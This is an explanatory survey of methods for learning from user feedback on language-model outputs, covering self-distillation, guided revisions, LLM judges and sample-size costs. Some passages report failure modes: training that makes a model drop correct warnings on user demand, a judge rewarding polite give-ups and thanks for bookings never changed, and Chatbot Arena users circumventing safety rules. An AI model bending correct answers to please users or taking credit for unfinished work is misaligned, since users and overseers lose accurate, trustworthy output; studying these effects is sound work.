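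Keeping the three most similar verdicts works when all the annotators judge the same response. It would work badly for landlord emails, because the tenant who disagrees may be the only one whose landlord ignored a letter.

Jin and colleagues used real users' comments by having a model rewrite its response after reading the user's next message. They discarded rewrites that a reward model scored lower than the original. They then trained on the remaining pairs of original and rewritten responses, together with a summary of each user's tastes, so that one person's preference for short answers wouldn't shorten everyone's answers.

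The paper replaced ChatGPT's responses with new ones from a Llama model, to avoid training on ChatGPT's writing, but kept the users' messages. This weakens the data, because a user who wrote "too long" was complaining about a response that is no longer there, and the replacement may have been short. The paper's best result on AlpacaEval, 77.9%, also came from a different version of the method, which ranked responses by the user's general tastes and didn't need a complaint about a particular response.

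Other methods use comments from models. Song and colleagues had a model criticize an answer and trained the answering model in two ways: to produce its improved second answer on the first try, and to predict the criticism. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MulFeRL*, asked for criticism only when every attempt at a maths problem had failed, because a method that learns from differences between scores can't learn when all the scores are zero. The model then tried again with the help of the criticism, and training used the new attempts only once a checker had confirmed that some were correct.

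The average score across eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning rose from 30.2 to 46.3, compared with 39.6 for training on right and wrong answers alone. An email has no checker to mark it right or wrong, and the closest equivalent is a user who compares the new draft with the old one.

### Self-distillation, token by token

In all the methods above, someone or something has to write a better output. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid this by using the user's reply to grade each part of the original output. They call the method *self-distillation*, because the model learns from its own reaction to the reply. It works on *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that a model writes one at a time:

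1. The model answers a request, and the user replies.
2. The same model reads the request again, this time with the user's reply added as a hint.
3. It doesn't write a new answer. It calculates how likely it would now be to write each token of the old one.
4. The change in each token's probability gives that token a score, called its *advantage*.
5. Training makes tokens with positive advantages more likely in response to the original request, and tokens with negative advantages less likely.

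The advantage is the difference between two logarithms:

advantage = log p(token | request, follow-up) − log p(token | request)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the token, and "follow-up" is the user's reply. Both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens in the answer. Suppose the model gave "convenient" a probability of 0.60 when it wrote "whenever is convenient for you". Given the reply "He'll just ignore this, it's far too polite", the probability falls to 0.15. The advantage is log 0.15 − log 0.60 = −1.39, using natural logarithms. The table adds two more invented examples from the same draft.

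| Token | Probability before the reply | Probability after the reply | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "convenient" | 0.60 | 0.15 | −1.39 |
| "boiler" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| "repair" | 0.30 | 0.45 | +0.41 |

Training would make the model less likely to write "convenient" here, slightly more likely to write "repair", and no more or less likely to write "boiler". In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for a more formal version of an email, and words such as "Hey" and "Just" received strongly negative advantages. When the user instead asked an unrelated arithmetic question, the advantages were close to zero throughout.

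The researchers tested the method on four models, using 14,000 WildFeedback conversations with about 50,000 user replies. Each cell shows the score before and after training.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | IFEval (exact instructions) | Arena-Hard v2 (maths and coding) | Arena-Hard v2 (creative writing) | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
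| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

The clearest decline was for Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, whose maths and coding score fell by 1.2 points, or about 13%. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models are worse at interpreting what a user's reply implies. Most of the gains for the two Olmo models are small enough to be due to chance.

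Older ChatGPT models had written the answers in the dataset, so the models in this experiment weren't grading their own answers. The researchers treat the results as an approximation of the full method. When they trained Qwen3-4B only to imitate the old answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, so the benefit came from the users' replies rather than the answers.

The quality of the replies mattered too. When trained on 14,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 points in maths and coding.

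### One score or many

A reward model gives the whole email a single score. If the score is low, a simple training method makes every token in the email less likely, including "boiler". The effect on "boiler" tends to even out over thousands of emails, since the word also appears in good ones, whereas self-distillation can pick out "convenient" from one reply.

A reward model can score outputs that nobody has commented on, whereas self-distillation needs a user's reply to each one. *WildReward*, by Peng, Qi and colleagues, trained a reward model directly on 186,000 examples of user feedback from WildChat, without turning them into preference pairs. A model like this could score a thousand new landlord emails overnight.

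Token scores also work poorly when information is missing. The tenant's draft contains no date, so there is no wrong date to penalize. If the model had guessed "3 November", the tenant's reply would have greatly raised the probability it assigned to that date, and training would have rewarded a lucky guess. A developer could avoid teaching the model to invent facts by adding the letter to the request before training, so that the model learns to use a date it has been given.

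The method also trains the model toward what the user asks for, whether or not it is sensible. A reply such as "Stop telling me I can't withhold rent" would make the model less likely to give that warning. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that the method can't by itself distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to manipulate the model, so the developer still has to remove complaints about correct answers before training.

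### Ambiguous reactions

Some replies don't show clearly whether the output was good. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, November 2026) tested what happens when a model learns from such replies. Two very small models worked for simulated users, mostly in an online shop. Using only the users' requests and reactions, another model judged which purchases were successful, and the shopping model trained on those purchases each night.

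One version of this judge scored polite disappointment as approval. In one case, the shopping model had bought nothing, and the user said "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The judge gave this reaction its top score. Three of the five models trained with this judge learned from one to three such reactions on the first night, and soon bought almost nothing.

Kongsilp then built a judge that first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict, and ignored it if not. It misread 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, compared with 15.8% before, but it also recognized only 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70%. After two weeks, four of five models trained with the new judge did nearly as well as models trained on the true outcomes. By day 60 they had lost most of that skill, even though few of their lessons were wrong. They were learning from only about two purchases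 a day, but Kongsilp didn't establish whether that caused the decline.

The new judge failed for a different reason in a customer-service test. The simulated customers couldn't see whether the model had changed their booking, so they often thanked it sincerely for work it hadn't done. About 80% of the conversations the judge accepted were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% after training with this judge, though it also fell to 13% when the model learned only from true successes.

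The study used tiny models and simulated users, so the exact rates may not carry over to a commercial chatbot. The two problems need different remedies. An interviewer model can ask a tenant who writes "Thanks, I'll do it myself" what was missing, though the study did not try this. If the tenant is pleased with an email that cites a non-existent law, someone has to check the law.

### Where the feedback came from

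Most of these projects used naturally occurring feedback or comments written by other models. None trained a model on follow-up dialogues with users who had rejected an output.

| Work | Source of the feedback | Did it train the answering model? |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, Jin and colleagues, Kleine Buening and colleagues | Mainly messages that ChatGPT users wrote unprompted | Yes |
| Peng and colleagues, WildReward | Messages that ChatGPT users wrote unprompted | No, it trained a reward model |
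| Wang and colleagues | Written comments from paid annotators | Yes |
| Song and colleagues; Li and colleagues, MulFeRL | Criticism from language models | Yes |
| Kongsilp | Reactions from simulated users | Yes |
| Hyk and Saisubramanian | Dialogues with participants and simulated users | No, it wrote rules |

The self-feeding chatbot from 2019, described earlier, came closest, since it trained on users' answers to its single question.

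A developer could use failure records with most of these methods. In self-distillation, for example, the tenant's explanation could replace the unprompted reply. That would probably help most when the unprompted reply is something like "try again", which gives the model little information. Nobody has yet shown how much it would help, or whether the improvement would justify the extra questions.

The developer would also need permission for this use. The tenant in the sample dialogue agreed that the company could keep the answers for a year to improve the product. After a year, the company can delete the record and any test or rule based on it, but it can't easily remove what a model has learned from the answers. If the company plans to train a model on the answers, it should say so in the opening message.

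## Whether an explanation produces a better answer than a rating

After a user rejects an answer, a model can revise it with the user's explanation (a *guided* revision) or without it (an *unguided* one). Two studies disagree about whether guided revisions are better. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu and colleagues found that answers written with the user's feedback were often no better than answers written without it, and called such feedback a noisy learning signal. In 2026 Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that guided revisions fixed many more faults than unguided ones, and attributed the earlier result to how researchers compare answers. Both studies relied on comments that users typed unprompted, not on follow-up dialogues, and the 2026 study also used imitations written by a model.

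### The case that feedback is noisy

Liu and colleagues read 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and labelled every user message after the first. LMSYS-Chat-1M was collected from Chatbot Arena, which people mostly use to test models. More than half of the labelled messages contained feedback. Praise was rare, and it was sometimes misleading because many of the Chatbot Arena users who praised an answer had been trying to get around the model's safety rules.

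The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to find feedback on a larger scale, but it made many mistakes. In the harder of two tests, 61% of the messages it flagged as feedback were feedback, and it missed almost two-thirds of the real cases. Only 30% of the messages it labelled as negative feedback were negative feedback. Some of the "complaints" in the rest of the study may therefore have been ordinary requests.

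For each of 1,000 apparent complaints per source, GPT-4o-mini then wrote two new answers, one using the request, the old answer and the complaint, and the other using only the request. A reward model scored both answers, either with or without the complaint in its input.

| How often the answer written with feedback won | Chatbot Arena | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model saw the complaint | 48% | 44% |
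| The reward model saw only the request | 19% | 9% |

The second row is unsurprising because the reward model wasn't shown the user's complaint. The first row is harder to dismiss because the answers written with feedback lost slightly more than half the time even when the reward model was shown the complaint.

The study's design may partly explain this result. The guided answers started from a rejected draft by an older, weaker model and may have kept some of its faults, while the other answers were written from scratch. A fairer comparison would have had GPT-4o-mini revise the same draft without the complaint.

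The researchers also trained two small models on 20,000 new answers of each kind. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, training on the guided answers gave better scores in three of four comparisons and made no difference in the fourth. On WildBench, whose requests are about five times as long, it gave worse scores in all four. In the worst case, the score was 31.8, compared with 51.7 for training on the answers written from the request alone.

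Liu and colleagues suggest that users who write detailed requests have already said what they want, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely. For example, a model trained on the reply "far too polite" might write a stern email for someone who asked for a friendly one. The training method probably also matters, since the self-distillation described earlier used the same kind of user replies and mostly improved models.

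### Planted errors and real complaints

Don-Yehiya and colleagues started with 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and answers from OpenAI's o3 model that they could assume were correct. They then had Gemini 3 Flash write four faulty versions of each answer, each with a different kind of error, for a total of 2,000.

| Planted error | Example from the study |
|---|---|
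| Reversed cause and effect | Higher interest rates cause inflation, instead of inflation forcing rates up |
| Missing detail | A command deletes every user account instead of only the inactive ones |
| Wrong name or number | A program loads the wrong software library |
| Reversed logic | An installation goes ahead only if the user is *not* an administrator |

Annotators checked 64 of these answers and agreed that 92% were now wrong. The researchers also tried creative writing, but only 59% of the errors in a sample of 32 spoiled the text, so they left it out of their main results. A letter to a landlord is somewhere between a program and a story, so the results may apply to it less well.

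The 1,000 real cases came from ShareLM, a public collection of conversations. The researchers kept only complaints that Gemini 3 Flash classified as ones that should apply to everyone with the same question. This step is the source of the 47.9% figure cited earlier. A human reviewer checked a sample of 165 of the model's classifications and agreed with 86% of them.

The filter used a narrow definition of complaints that apply to everyone. Its instructions gave "I don't like your tone" and "Make it shorter" as examples of complaints to discard, so "Far too polite" would probably have been excluded too. The 47.9% is therefore roughly the share of complaints about errors and missing information, and the rest could include preferences that most users share.

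Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, revised each faulty answer with and without the feedback. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had dealt with the fault.

| Revising model | Cases | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | Planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% | 61% |
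| Gemini 3 Flash | Real complaints | 70% | 89% | 63% |
| Qwen3-8B | Real complaints | 26% | 53% | 36% |

The last column shows how many of the faults left after an unguided revision would disappear with feedback. By that measure, Gemini 3 Flash benefited about as much as the small model on planted errors, although its success rate rose by only nine points.

The figures for Qwen3-8B on planted errors are uncertain. An appendix gives 49.2% and 80.8% instead. The paper also counts the cases that only the guided revision fixed, and that count is too low for either pair of figures if the model revised all 2,000 answers. Both pairs show a gain of more than 30 points.

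### "Wrong" compared with a reason

Part of the study comes close to comparing a rating with an explanation. Gemini 3 Flash wrote feedback on each planted error at the three levels of detail described earlier, in the style of a hurried user: "Nope.", "Check your if statement." and "It should be True, not False." The researchers tested each of the two less detailed levels on 400 answers.

| What the revising model was told | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
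|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the fault | 86.3% fixed | 49.2% fixed |
| That the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What was wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Each model got about a third of the benefit of a full explanation when told only that its answer was wrong. Telling the models what was wrong gave Gemini 3 Flash about 70% of the benefit but Qwen3-8B only 53%, so the weaker model depended more on being told the solution. A developer with a small model should therefore have the interviewer ask what output the user wanted as well as what was wrong.

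The rows are not fully comparable, because the top and bottom ones come from the full set of answers and the rest from a smaller set. An appendix reports Gemini 3 Flash's results on what appears to be the smaller set, where it fixed 81.7% of answers with no feedback, 84.9% when told the answer was wrong, and 90.9% when told what was wrong. The gain from being told only that the answer was wrong could be due to chance. For reversed causes and effects, the success rate fell from 84.8% to 79.6% with that feedback, though this may also be due to chance.

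Some of the comments at the weakest level contained more information than a thumbs-down. For example, one comment for missing details was "Incomplete.", which hints at what was wrong. The model also had some information when it made the unguided revisions, since it had instructions to look for gaps and inaccuracies in the old answer. A developer who requests a revision after a thumbs-down gives the model about as much information as it had for those unguided revisions.

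The value of a rating therefore probably lies between those in the first two rows. If so, a full explanation added 6 to 9 percentage points more than a rating would have for Gemini 3 Flash, and 21 to 32 points more for Qwen3-8B.

The advantage may be larger when a model has to correct its own mistakes. A planted error is a single mistake in an otherwise good answer, and a capable model can often spot it without help. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave models 1,000 difficult questions, many from university and law exams, and passed an answer only if it met every item on a checklist of about ten criteria.

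| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was given before its second attempt | Answers that passed |
|---|---|
| (First attempt) | 29.5% |
| Only the chance to revise | 30.7% |
| The full checklist, without its results | 70.7% |
| The criteria it had failed | 76.4% |

Most of the improvement came from telling the model what the examiners wanted, and telling it which criteria it had failed added a little more. In a failure record, the closest equivalent to the examiners' checklist is the user's intent and the output they wanted, but a checklist that also determines the grade is much more complete than anything a user would say. When Lee and colleagues revealed only half of the criteria, models met most of those but still did poorly on the ones they weren't shown, so a user who mentions one of three faults should expect the model to fix only that one.

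Explanations should help most when the AI is missing a fact, such as the date of the tenant's letter, but neither study tested this kind of fault. Don-Yehiya and colleagues instructed the models to use only information available when the user first asked, so a comment that supplied a new fact would have been of limited use.

### Why LLM judges preferred uncorrected answers

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge the guided revisions against the unguided ones. They gave it the conversation before the faulty answer, but not the feedback. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions of planted errors, the judge chose the unguided version in 37.8% of cases, the guided version in 27.2%, and a tie in the rest.

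Some of those choices were reasonable, because the unguided revision had usually fixed the error too and might have been better in other ways. The researchers therefore looked separately at cases where only the guided revision had fixed the error.

| Revising model | Cases | Number | Judge chose the corrected answer | Judge chose the uncorrected answer | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Planted errors | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
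| Qwen3-8B | Planted errors | 574 | 80.8% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Real complaints | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Real complaints | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

The judge could recognise the planted errors when nothing else differed between two answers, choosing the original over the damaged version at least 96% of the time. Two complete revisions differ in many places, so a wrong word is easier to overlook. Unguided revisions also changed the style more often, while guided ones concentrated on content, and the judge seems to have favoured the more polished style.

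Further polishing didn't solve this. The researchers revised uncorrected answers again, once with feedback and once without. In the 123 cases where only the version with feedback fixed the fault, the judge chose that version just 34.2% of the time.

A judge is also more likely to miss errors that it couldn't have fixed without feedback. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen3-8B's revisions, it chose the corrected answer 87.7% of the time if it had been able to fix the error unaided, but 72.2% of the time if it had needed feedback. This helps explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro judged Qwen3-8B's revisions more accurately than those of Gemini 3 Flash, which is closer to it in ability. In a small test with another open model, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 95.2% of the time.

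A company that grades its best model with a judge of similar strength is therefore in the worst position. It also usually has no correct answer to give the judge. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites research in which judges without a correct answer to refer to tended to overrate wrong answers.

These mistakes can also get into training data. If a developer had used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label the 205 planted-error pairs in the table, it would have marked the uncorrected answer as better in about 80 of them, and a model trained on those 80 pairs would learn to prefer answers with the error.

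### Weak points in the evidence

The 2026 study's main weakness is that it measured success against the feedback itself. This works for planted errors, because the researchers knew what each error was. On real complaints, it measures whether the model followed the feedback. If a tenant objected to the correct warning about withholding rent, a revision that dropped the warning would pass the check, and a judge that preferred the version with the warning would be counted as wrong. The researchers tried to filter out such complaints, and they treat the check on real cases as an approximation. The 34.0% in the table is therefore not a reliable measure of how often the judge was right.

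Human annotators disagreed with the automatic check on many real cases. Kappa was 0.81 on 94 planted errors but 0.24 on 63 real complaints. The check may still have been right in most cases, but people still need to confirm the rise from 70% to 89%. The annotators also said they couldn't rule out new errors in the revisions, because the answers were long and covered many fields.

The comments on planted errors were better than most comments from real users. The model that wrote them had planted the errors and knew the solutions, so its explanations were nearly always true, whereas real users sometimes confabulate.

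The planted errors are good evidence that a correct explanation helps a model fix an error, and that judges often miss the fix. The evidence on how much real users' explanations help is much weaker.

The study also only partly answers Liu and colleagues. Their own figures support the criticism of judges, since showing the reward model the complaint raised the guided answers' share of wins from 19% to 48% in one dataset and from 9% to 44% in the other. But the guided answers still won less than half the time, and they should have won more often than that if poor judging were the whole explanation.

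Explanations that researchers ask for may be more useful than the remarks users type unprompted. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 1,058 paid participants to chat with AI models about their own tasks and privately note what they thought of the responses. These notes showed 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, while the participants' messages in the same conversations showed only 450.

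The researchers had a small model revise the disappointing responses and then trained it to prefer the revisions. Its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 24.6% to 44.0% when the messages guided the revisions and to 47.9% when the private notes did. The notes provided more than twice as many training examples, which could account for their larger gain. The researchers didn't test revisions made when the model knew only that the user was dissatisfied, so the experiment doesn't compare explanations with ratings.

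It does suggest that developers can't get the same information by having a model guess. Three leading models tried to infer what participants had thought of a response, using the participant's next message when there was one. Their guesses averaged 2.54 on a scale from 1 to 5 for how closely they matched the notes.

### How to check a revision

A developer who wants to know whether an explanation helped should check whether the revision fixes the stated fault, as well as comparing the answers overall. In the tenant's case, the developer would ask whether the new email mentions the letter of 3 November, whether it says the tenant will call the council if nobody comes by Friday, and whether it leaves out "whenever is convenient for you". The developer should write these questions before seeing the revisions and apply them to both the guided and unguided versions.

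Fixing the stated fault can also make other parts of the output worse. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, tested five AI research agents that write long reports. A model simulated the user and asked for changes, and the agents made more than 90% of them. But when the model asked for a specific change in content, the revisions did worse on an average of 31% of the criteria that the first draft had at least partly met. When the agents were told only to reflect on the report and revise it, the figure was about 13%.

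An explanation can therefore lead to a worse answer overall than a bare rejection, even when the model does what the user asked. A revision can damage less in an email than in a long report, but a firmer draft could still leave out the request for a repair. The developer should list what the old draft got right and check that the new one keeps it. A more precise instruction also helps. When Chen and colleagues turned the feedback into a step-by-step editing plan, the share of criteria that OpenAI's agent damaged fell from 29.6% to 16.1%.

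An overall comparison is still useful for finding problems that nobody thought to list, such as clumsy phrasing. If an LLM judge makes the comparison, it should see the user's explanation and preferably be much stronger than the model that wrote the revisions. A judge that sees the explanation may favor a revision for following it, even when the user was wrong, so the developer should first remove complaints about correct answers. If a revision passes the direct checks but loses the comparison, a person should read both versions.

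Human verdicts remain necessary even with a good method for correcting the judge's biases. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such method can reduce the number of correct labels needed by more than half. A developer who would need 200 reliable verdicts without a judge still needs at least 100 with one. For an email to a landlord, the tenant can provide one of these verdicts by choosing blind between revisions, as described earlier.

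## Choosing a method for a given purpose and budget

A developer who can afford only one method should choose it according to what they will do with the answers.

| Purpose | Usual choice | When another method is better |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | Side-by-side comparisons | Binary ratings, if the developer also needs to know whether the best model is good enough |
| Training a reward model | Side-by-side comparisons | Follow-up dialogues, if the outputs are long and one explanation can lead to several corrected versions |
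| Finding unknown failures | Follow-up dialogues | Binary ratings, if the saved conversations show plainly what went wrong |
| Learning one user's wishes | Follow-up dialogues | Side-by-side comparisons, if the user can recognize a good output but can't describe one |
| Checking a fix | Blind side-by-side comparisons | Binary ratings from a randomized trial, if the fix changes the whole conversation and not just one output |

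A study of legal work gives good support for using comparisons to rank outputs. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 complete 30 legal tasks, varying its instructions to produce work at three levels of quality. Practising lawyers judged the results in two ways, by scoring one document against a checklist and by choosing the better of two. The comparisons put the levels in almost the right order, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The checklist scores reached only 0.15 and took more than twice as long. A checklist is more elaborate than a thumbs-down, but both are ratings of a single output. The checklists may also have omitted the qualities that the instructions changed, which would make checklist scoring look worse than it is.

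Language models can supply many of the comparisons used for training. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of training data at equal budgets: human choices, at about $1.30 per pair, and pairs written and judged by language models, at one or two cents each. At budgets up to $1,000, models trained on the synthetic pairs were as good or better. Human choices gave better results only at $13,000, and only on general helpfulness for two of the three models. A language model graded the results, which may have biased them towards models trained on another language model's choices. Even so, it makes sense to reserve the budget for human answers for information a model can't infer, such as the fact that a user's landlord ignored an earlier letter.

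Paying for explanations can be worthwhile in training when outputs are long. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked the passages they disliked and gave reasons. A small Llama model then rewrote its answers one passage at a time, and the researchers trained it to prefer each version to the one before. Based on human judgments, they estimated that the resulting model would beat one trained on ordinary comparisons about 73% of the time. But only 263 judgments were spread over seven models, so the true figure could be anywhere from 51% to 81%.

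The best evidence on finding unknown problems comes from market research. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) budgeted about $5,000 for each of three ways to ask homeowners about buying windows and doors (*AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*).

| Method | Cost per interview | Interviews | Distinct needs found | Needs found in 24 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
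| AI interviewer | $33.33 | 139 | 238 | 112 |
| Fixed questions | $33.33 | 154 | 188 | 76 |
| Professional interviewer | $163.33 | 24 | 109 | 109 |

The AI interviewer's lead over fixed questions is probably smaller than it looks. Four of the ten most common "needs" are versions of wanting good value, so people who talked longer may have raised the count by restating the same need. The cost of both automated methods also included a $20 platform fee. A developer with a plain text box wouldn't pay that fee, and $5,000 would then have bought 375 sets of answers to the fixed questions.

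The longer AI interviews were no more useful than the fixed questions for predicting what each person would like. Deng and colleagues had a language model imitate each participant and guess how they would rate adverts and mailings. On a scale where 100% means identical ratings, the guesses scored 74.3% with the AI interviews, 74.2% with the fixed questions, and about 73% with only demographic details.

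He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had more success with explanations in *PERSONAJUDGE*. They showed a model up to eight of a person's past choices between chatbot responses and asked it to predict new ones. The best versions beat a model given no information about the person by up to 9.9 percentage points. Spoken explanations of the past choices helped most, while records of clicks and scrolling often made the predictions worse.

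The two results may differ because the explanations were about the same kind of choice the model had to predict, while the interviews never mentioned the adverts. Deng and colleagues did predict ratings better when they added the person's reaction to one similar advert. To find out what a tenant wants, an interviewer model should therefore ask about a draft email rather than about the tenant's taste in emails generally.

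### What an answer costs

CLUE's interviews averaged 497 seconds, and Liu and colleagues kept 60.6% of the sessions. If the discarded interviews took as long as the rest, each usable one required 497 / 0.606 = 820 seconds, or about 13.7 minutes, of participants' time. If we also allow for the poor sessions that the filter probably missed, this rises to about 18 minutes.

One minute is a fair assumption for a comparison, since annotators in He and colleagues' study took about 57 seconds to choose between two responses. They took another 4.6 to 5.1 minutes to explain the choice aloud while watching a replay of what they had done. By these figures, one usable CLUE interview takes as long as nearly 14 comparisons.

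Explaining faults adds proportionally less time when outputs are long. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators needed 419 seconds for a plain comparison, because they had to read a difficult question, a source document and two long answers. Marking and explaining the faults as well brought the total to 455 seconds, 9% more. Most of the time goes into reading, and a user who has just rejected a draft has usually read it already.

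CLUE's interviews also covered whole conversations, which averaged 6.6 topics, so a dialogue about one email should be shorter. If each dialogue took the two minutes that the interviewer promised the tenant, and the same share were usable, getting one usable dialogue would take an average of 3.3 minutes of interview time.

Prices vary as much as times. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that trained annotators spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. Banerjee and colleagues calculated their figure of $1.30 per sample by dividing an older project's bill for crowdworkers, at least $60,000, by the number of samples. A public website like the one Termignon and colleagues used can collect comparisons for little more than the cost of running the models, but its visitors decide what to ask. Cheap pairs can also do little to improve a model. When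 the Skywork team added 12 million unchecked pairs to its starting set, the reward model hardly improved.

### How many answers are enough

A hundred hours of participants' time yields 6,000 one-minute comparisons or about 440 usable interviews, but a developer may need far fewer interviews than comparisons.

Suppose a cause lies behind 5% of rejections, and interviews report it correctly whenever it applies. The chance that *n* random interviews all miss it is 0.95ⁿ. With 59 interviews, that chance is 4.8%, so the developer has a 95% chance of hearing about the cause at least once. At 13.7 minutes each, the interviews take 13.4 hours.

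Measuring how often people prefer one draft to another takes more answers. For a 95% interval, the number needed is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

For a preference rate near 50% and a margin of error of 3 percentage points, this gives about 1,070 comparisons, or 17.8 hours. The interviews therefore take less time in total, although each one takes nearly 14 times as long as a comparison. If neither draft includes a date, even 1,070 comparisons can't reveal that it is missing.

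Finding rarer causes takes many more dialogues. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* (Weller, Vickers and colleagues, 2018) gives the figure for 20%, and the same formula gives the others.

| Share of rejections due to the cause | Dialogues for a 95% chance of meeting it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The number of dialogues needed depends more on how rare the causes are than on how many there are, as van Rijnsoever (2017) found in simulations in *(I Can't Get No) Saturation*. A developer needs 86 dialogues for a 95% chance of encountering all four causes if each lies behind 5% of rejections, but 239 for the same chance of encountering a single cause that lies behind 1.25%.

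Interviewers often stop when they hear nothing new. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes one such rule, analysing perhaps ten interviews and then stopping once three more add nothing. Thirteen interviews are too few here, because a cause behind 5% of rejections has a 51% chance of appearing in none of them.

Fifty-nine dialogues are enough only if every affected user names the cause correctly. If only half do, the developer needs 119. A single mention is also easy to dismiss. To have a 95% chance of hearing the cause three times, the developer needs 124 dialogues, even if every explanation is right. Probing can help. In Weller and colleagues' data, samples of ten people produced 95% of the most prominent ideas when everyone listed all they could think of, but 53% when the researchers counted only three answers per person.

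A sample of 1,070 comparisons has a margin of error of 3 points, but it will fail to detect a true 53-to-47 preference about half the time. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives the number of comparisons needed for a 90% chance of detecting a real preference as 2.63/δ², where δ is the preference's distance from 50%. For a 53-to-47 split, δ is 0.03, so about 2,920 comparisons without ties are needed. A smaller sample that finds no difference doesn't show that the two models are equally good.

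Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 comparisons. A pilot that small can identify a large difference but not measure a small one. For example, if 28 of 50 people prefer the new draft, the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 69%.

More comparisons are needed because people are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days and preferred the same response only 68% of the time. Ignoring ties, we would expect this rate if each answer had a 20% chance of being a mistake. A true preference of 60% would then appear as 56%, and detecting it would take about 730 comparisons instead of 263.

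### A combined collection for the landlord emails

A developer with more than a few hours can use all three methods, each for the part it does best.

| Step | Answers | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find where failures occur with ratings | Thousands | Almost none | Almost none |
| Name the causes with dialogues | 124 usable | 13.7 | 28.3 |
| Measure the causes with controlled pairs | 1,070 | 1 | 17.8 |
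| Check the fix blind | 526 | 1 | 8.8 |

The total is about 55 hours. At $12 an hour, roughly what CLUE's participants earned, that costs $660 before platform fees and staff time. Staff time may well cost more than participants' time, since two people who each spend five minutes on every failure record would need about 21 hours.

Ratings help the developer decide which outputs to investigate. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 9% of emails to landlords and 4% of other emails. The landlord emails may be worse, or people in a dispute may be quicker to click. The developer can test this by asking a random sample of all users for a rating. If the gap disappears, it was due to which users chose to rate.

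The interviewer model then invites randomly chosen users who rejected a landlord email, until the developer has 124 usable dialogues. Nonresponse bias may distort the results, but the paid follow-up described earlier would reveal it. Some users may also confabulate, which the controlled pairs can expose.

For each cause, the developer makes controlled pairs from a new random sample of rejected drafts and asks the users who requested them which version they would send, if either. The share of drafts that become acceptable after the change shows how common the cause is, and the strength of the preference partly shows how serious it is. A tenant could like an email that needlessly threatens to call the council and still lose the tenancy because of it, so a housing adviser should also read a sample. If 1,070 pairs are divided among four causes, each gets about 267, which gives a margin of error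 of 6 percentage points.

The edits may change more than the developer intended, for example the length as well as the tone. To check, the developer can ask readers who don't know the purpose to list every difference between the two versions. Yang and colleagues took a similar precaution by having a lawyer with over 30 years' experience review ways of producing their quality levels.

Careless answers are another risk, especially if paid annotators stand in for the users. A few pairs of drafts with only trivial differences will show whether people tend to pick the one on the left. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) asked annotators to explain 28% of their choices in writing and removed those who repeatedly gave poor or copied reasons. Written reasons would also show whether people chose the firmer email for something other than its tone.

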